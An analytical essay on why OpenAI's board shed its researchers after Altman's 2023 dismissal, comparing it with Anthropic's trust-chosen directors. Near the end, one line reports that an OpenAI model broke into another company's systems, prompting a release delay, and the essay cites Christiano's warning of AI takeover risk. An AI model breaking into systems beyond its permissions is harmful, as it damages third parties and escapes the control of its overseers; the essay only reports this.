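In March 2024, just after OpenAI named three executives to its board, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that the board had shed its origins as "a quirky group of academics and techies". She thought OpenAI was now telling people to take its directors seriously. Her description of the newcomers was fair, but it doesn't explain why the researchers left or why two other researchers later joined. At least four explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for the kind of oversight OpenAI's backers will tolerate.

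### What each explanation predicts

Investors and managers may have objected to AI safety expertise itself. A director who studies how AI can go wrong will find reasons for delay that a banker would never think of, and delaying a product costs money. In a September 2026 radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner said that the leading companies are locked in a race and that there is no "settled science" of how to develop AI safely. If she is right, a specialist who wants to stop a release has to rely largely on her own judgment, which investors cannot predict. Investors could therefore want to keep such specialists off a board without being hostile to safety in general.

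Employees and investors may instead have objected to directors who were prepared to dismiss Altman. They had tied their plans to him, so a board that could remove him overnight put those plans at risk. An economist or a banker who was equally ready to dismiss him would then have been just as unwelcome.

The old board may also have been bad at its job. It dismissed the head of a company worth about $86 billion without preparing the staff, the investors or Microsoft, and had to reverse the decision within days. Even someone who shared the directors' opinion of Altman might have wanted to replace them with people who had run large organizations and been through a crisis.

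Finally, OpenAI might have recruited executives and financiers even without Sam Altman's dismissal. A company that raises billions of dollars and prepares for a stock market listing needs directors who can check its accounts and question its bankers. On this view, the dismissal only sped up the change.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to safety expertise | Safety specialists stay off the board, however well they get on with Altman | A safety specialist who gets real power |
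| Aversion to directors who might dismiss Altman | Everyone who voted against him leaves, and specialists who had no part in it are welcome | A director who voted against him and stays |
| Inexperience of the old board | People who have run large organizations replace those who have not | Departures that inexperience cannot explain |
| Needs of a growing company | Finance and governance specialists join as fundraising and a listing approach | Departures that growth did not require |

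More than one of these explanations can be true. Altman may have cared most about his job, and Nadella about competence, while both supported the same new directors.

### D'Angelo, Kolter and Christiano

Both researchers on the board in November 2023 voted to dismiss Altman, so it is hard to tell whether directors' fields or their votes explain the change in the board's expertise. The most useful cases for separating the two explanations are an executive who voted with the researchers and researchers who joined the board later.

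| | Voted to dismiss Altman | Joined the board afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and AI policy scholars | Sutskever and Toner, who lost their seats | Kolter and Christiano |
| Others | D'Angelo, who stayed, and McCauley, a borderline case, who lost her seat | Taylor, Summers and seven more |

D'Angelo's case weakens the explanation that only willingness to dismiss Altman determined which directors stayed. Transformer reported Toner as saying that all four directors, including D'Angelo, "couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Yet D'Angelo kept his seat and later joined the committee that can block a release.

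However, Altman had demanded that all four directors resign, so D'Angelo may have kept his seat because the departing directors negotiated for it, not because Altman's side wanted him.

Sutskever, Altman and Brockman all lost their board seats in the settlement, which left no founder or employee on the board. That is enough to explain why Sutskever, a scientist, lost his seat while D'Angelo kept his. Sutskever had publicly regretted his vote and signed the staff letter, while D'Angelo is not known to have expressed similar regret.

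Of the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, only D'Angelo kept his seat. He was the only one running a company at the time. He was also the only man of the three, he had been discussing Altman's return with Murati, and Altman had not tried to push him off the board as he had with Toner. Any of these differences could explain why he stayed. If McCauley counts as an entrepreneur, one of the two non-researchers also lost her seat, so a director's field is even less useful for predicting who stayed.

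Kolter and Christiano both sit on the Safety and Security Committee, and neither was on the board that dismissed Altman. Their membership is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's backers would not accept safety expertise.

### Whether safety expertise was the obstacle

The best evidence of an aversion to safety expertise comes from the week of the settlement. Nadella suggested nobody with a background in safety, and the initial board had no AI researcher. But Nadella's explanation, that he did not think safety was the problem, sounds more like indifference than hostility. Indifference also fits Kolter's arrival in August 2024 much better, because someone who is indifferent to safety expertise won't look for it but won't resist it if someone else proposes it later.

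The researchers' own views are also hard to reconcile with hostility. Toner, who lost her seat, is the less alarmed of the two outside researchers with the best-known forecasts. When the radio interviewer asked her to rate her worry from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that the world was about to end, she said she was "around a 4" for current systems. She wanted to know how fast that number should rise.

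In November 2026 she spoke to Nilay Patel on Decoder, a podcast from The Verge. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she criticized people in AI safety who call some capabilities too dangerous to let spread, because she thought they underestimated how well society can adapt. For example, she said hundreds of thousands of people in the United States have the training to make biological weapons, but there have not been many attacks. She attributed this partly to scarce knowledge and partly to limited access to materials and synthetic DNA. She was more worried about alignment, which she did not think was on track to be solved.

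Christiano, whom the board chose, is far more worried. When he joined, he put the risk of losing control of AI within a year at 4 percent, and by November he saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to *AI #194* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that developers should slow down where necessary, and that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take international coordination.

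If investors and managers had wanted to keep alarm about AI out of the boardroom, he was a strange person to let in. (Toner's views may have changed since 2023, and her 4 out of 10 is not a probability, so one can't compare it directly with Christiano's 4 percent.)

It is still possible that OpenAI's backers accept safety researchers as long as they stay away from decisions about the company's budget, strategy and executives. Kolter and Christiano can help stop a release, but they have no vote on the board of OpenAI Group, which makes those decisions.

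This arrangement is partly due to Delaware and California, which required the committee's chair and at least one other director to serve only on the Foundation's board. But the second director did not have to be a researcher, so the Foundation could have met the condition by moving D'Angelo or Seligman off the company's board and giving Christiano a vote there. It may have kept Christiano off that board to avoid worsening his conflict of interest, since he kept his job at the government centre that tests the company's models.

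The two researchers' lack of votes is equally consistent with the idea of protecting Altman, since the matters they cannot vote on include appointing and dismissing executives. They still have some indirect power, because the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors.

People who think OpenAI resists safety expertise can also cite its dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Two of them repeated their accusation against the company in an interview with Roose and Newton (2026), *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*. Even if the researchers are right, the episode is evidence about how managers treat employees, and little evidence of whom the board or investors would accept as a director.

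### Directors who might dismiss Altman

When Patel asked Toner whether she would vote to remove Altman again, she said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Anyone who wanted to be sure Altman would keep his job therefore had a good reason, unrelated to her knowledge of AI, to want her off the board.

Her remark about pain seems at odds with WilmerHale's finding that the directors had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company. Both can be true if the directors expected a painful quarrel but not that almost all the staff would threaten to leave. That would match Sutskever's testimony that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

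In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner again attributed the vote to a loss of trust. When Patel asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said her position was clear, and that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in quite a bad way. According to Infobae, she wanted different structures and more people with more perspectives involved.

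She told SRF that AI companies should disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and should let independent auditors test their systems. Neither demand depends on who sits on a company's board, perhaps because she has seen how little a board's vote can achieve.

The rules on dismissing the chief executive offer some support for the idea that OpenAI wanted to protect Altman. If OpenAI has made it harder to dismiss him since the restructuring of October 2025, as the newsletter Shopifreaks reported, neither the old board's inexperience nor the company's need for capital easily explains the change. A higher threshold could prevent hasty decisions, but WilmerHale had criticized the lack of notice and inquiry, and a rule requiring those would have addressed the problem more directly.

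The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination". She wrote that the new directors were pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors and might nudge Altman to spend less. On her reading, the board does restrain its chief executive, but on financial matters.

Nobody can test her prediction unless the directors come to distrust Altman. Experienced executives also may not be more docile than researchers. Directors of large companies replace chief executives fairly often, and people like Seligman and Vince would know to have a successor ready and the main investors informed. If they turned against Altman, they would probably be harder to defeat than the directors of 2023.

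### The old board's inexperience and the case for the new one

OpenAI's directors since 2024 have experience that the old board lacked. The Information noted that Seligman had been through the major cyberattack on Sony in 2014. Between them, the three executives who joined in March 2024 served on the boards of companies including Pfizer, Paramount Global and Shopify. They also brought contacts in healthcare, philanthropy, entertainment and consumer technology. Directors with that background would have been less likely to dismiss a chief executive without first deciding what to tell his staff.

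Taylor and Summers argued in The Economist in 2024 that the old directors had also misjudged what Altman owed them. Toner had complained that the board learned of ChatGPT on Twitter. According to The Decoder, Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI had released GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, eight months earlier, and that ChatGPT was only a research project whose commercial success nobody could have foreseen. If so, Altman had failed to tell the board about a launch that seemed minor at the time.

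This is the best answer to Toner's most famous example, and it is partly convincing because ChatGPT looked minor before its release. Critics were still appalled by what Toner described, which Gary Marcus called "insane" in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. Zilis's testimony about the board's alarm also counts against the reply. A board responsible for the public's safety may want to hear about a product for the general public even if management expects few people to use it. The reply doesn't address Toner's claims about the OpenAI Startup Fund or the safety processes.

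The new board's defenders have more evidence now than they had in 2024. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Toner told WBOI that taking more time was "a good decision on their part". Her approval is stronger evidence than the company's own praise because she lost her board seat over Altman. Christiano has also praised how seriously his new colleagues take the risks.

The directors' share of the credit is less clear. Toner was praising the company, and no published account shows that the board was involved in the decision. Christiano wrote on the day the Foundation announced his appointment, so he had hardly had time to see his colleagues at work. The strongest defence of the new board is that a company under its control has accepted costly delays for safety. Critics can reply that managers might have done the same under any board after one of their models broke into another company's systems.

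Inexperience explains who joined the board better than it explains who left. OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023, so it could have added people like Taylor and Summers while keeping Toner and McCauley. D'Angelo shared responsibility for the badly handled dismissal, but he stayed. McCauley, who left, had been a chief executive, though of a much smaller company. The new directors, though more experienced, also made mistakes. They had no written report of the WilmerHale review to pass on to their successors, and they had accepted Summers although his friendship with Epstein was already public.

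### Finance appointments and the planned listing

The best evidence that OpenAI chose directors to suit its financial needs is that it appointed Vélez and Vince soon after confirming its filing. Dina called them the kind of "Wall Street ballast" that a company assembles before it faces public investors.

The listing explains the appointments of 2023 and March 2024 much less well, because they came more than two years before the filing. OpenAI's general need for money explains them better, because the company was negotiating a large share sale when the board dismissed Sam Altman and has kept raising capital since.

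There are also signs that executives would have joined without the crisis. OpenAI had considered Taylor for a seat before the dismissal, and the board already included business people, such as Hoffman and Zilis, at the start of 2023. If the board had filled its empty seats in an orderly way that year, it might well look much as it does now, except that Toner would still be a member.

Growth cannot explain why three directors left in November 2023. OpenAI's financial needs account for most of the directors it added later, but those needs did not require the three to leave, because a board with eleven members has room for both a policy scholar and an audit chair.

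### Whose preferences shaped the board

Several groups put pressure on the old board for different reasons, so speaking of what "investors and management" wanted is misleading.

Investors wanted Altman back, and Thrive Capital tied its share purchase to his return. There is very little evidence of what they thought about directors' fields of expertise. They have kept investing in OpenAI at rising valuations since September 2024, when the Safety and Security Committee, chaired by an AI researcher, gained the power to delay releases. So either they can tolerate safety experts having that power, or they do not expect the committee to use it against their interests. A case in which the committee blocked a profitable release would help show which is true, but none is public.

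Microsoft had its own motive, since Nadella objected to two candidates over their ties to competitors. Microsoft's influence came from OpenAI's dependence on its money and computers. Fortune (2023) reported that, at the time of the crisis, Microsoft had handed over only part of the money it had committed. It also quoted an earlier judgment by its writer Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI's structure "was basically a time bomb", because relying on one company for most of its cash and computing power gave that company control that no document mentioned. This gave Microsoft a reason to want predictable directors, but it does not show that Microsoft cared whether they understood AI safety.

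The evidence of personal motives is strongest for Altman. He tried to get Toner off the board after her paper and demanded that all four directors resign, both of which are consistent with wanting to be rid of critics. But he was on the board when it later appointed Kolter and Christiano. How he voted is not public, although OpenAI is unlikely to have made either appointment if he had strongly opposed it.

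Nearly all employees signed the letter demanding that the directors step down, but their signatures are poor evidence of what expertise they wanted on the board, since people who wanted more safety expertise and people who wanted less could both sign. Some signed to protect their shares, some may have feared Altman, and one employee, Rosie Campbell, signed for the sake of safety.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had no visible part in choosing the initial board. In 2025 they protected the committee's powers and required some separation between the two boards, so they clearly wanted oversight of safety to survive the restructuring. Their influence doesn't explain Kolter's appointment, because he joined in August 2024, before Delaware's review began. They did create the requirement that Christiano's seat satisfied, but the Foundation chose him to fill it.

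During the crisis, investors, Microsoft, management and most employees all wanted Altman to return, so the settlement does not show which of them, if any, also objected to researchers. The surviving messages come mostly from Altman's side, which makes this harder to determine. Similar records from D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley might show whether anyone suggested keeping a safety specialist and who refused.

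### The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a useful comparison because most of the company's directors are chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has also never had a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. If the Trust also prefers executives as directors, OpenAI's choice of executives could be explained without hostile investors or a chief executive intent on protecting himself.

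The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to act through the directors it elects. Anthropic also has a board of seven. The table lists the directors and the four trustees as of late October 2026.

| Person | Position | Background |
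|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Director and chief executive | AI researcher and co-founder |
| Daniela Amodei | Chair of the board and president | Co-founder |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Venture capitalist |
| Jay Kreps | Director | Software entrepreneur |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director | Former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
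| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the trust | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Chief executive of a national security think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Academic economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard |

The trust's appointment of Narasimhan gave its choices a majority on the seven-member board, according to Tokenfeed, a minor news site. The trust's other three choices were most likely Kreps, Hastings and Liddell, an inference based on the two Amodeis running the company and Razavi coming from an investor. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it said that stockholders and the trust both elect directors.

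If the inference is right, three of the trust's four choices have built or run companies and the fourth is a former official. None is an AI researcher. So the trust seems to favour executives, much as OpenAI's board does.

Anthropic's trustees include scholars, but the directors they help to choose come mostly from business. Anthropic (2026) said it valued Bernanke's experience of how economies react to disruption, and it could have said the same of Summers. Bernanke spent more than two decades as an academic and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. Stubbs, who joined in October, helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. He has also written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He sits on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

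Anthropic's prospectus describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and sets their intended number at five, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, though one seat is empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor who had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, joined the trust in January 2026 and left it to work for the company, as Anthropic announced. Fidji Simo similarly moved from OpenAI's board into its management.

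Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Standard. OpenAI's equivalent has two AI researchers among its five probable members, so on this measure OpenAI now has more independent AI expertise in its safety oversight than Anthropic. However, the two committees may have very different powers, and Reuters did not describe those of Anthropic's committee.

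The comparison with Anthropic weakens the case that OpenAI's preference for executives must reflect an aversion to safety expertise. But Anthropic differs from OpenAI in that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an AI researcher with a vote on the board, and he founded the company with others who had left OpenAI. The trustees may think that Anthropic's management already knows plenty about AI and needs outsiders with experience of running large organizations. Having AI experts in management is not the same as oversight, though, because Amodei is one of the people the board is supposed to supervise.

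The comparison also cannot separate the effect of inexperience from the needs of a growing company. Anthropic is preparing for a listing too. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements* page. It expects a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The trustees could have chosen executives because any large company needs experienced directors, or because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

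Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on Anthropic's unusual governance. Its founders have prepared for some of that pressure through a company they control. It will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose, so public investors will be unable to outvote the founders on these matters.

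Anthropic's founders have also limited the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them outvote the trust if the employees agree, and he expects the founders to largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. By contrast, Altman and OpenAI's staff had no legal power over the board in November 2023 and had to threaten to leave.
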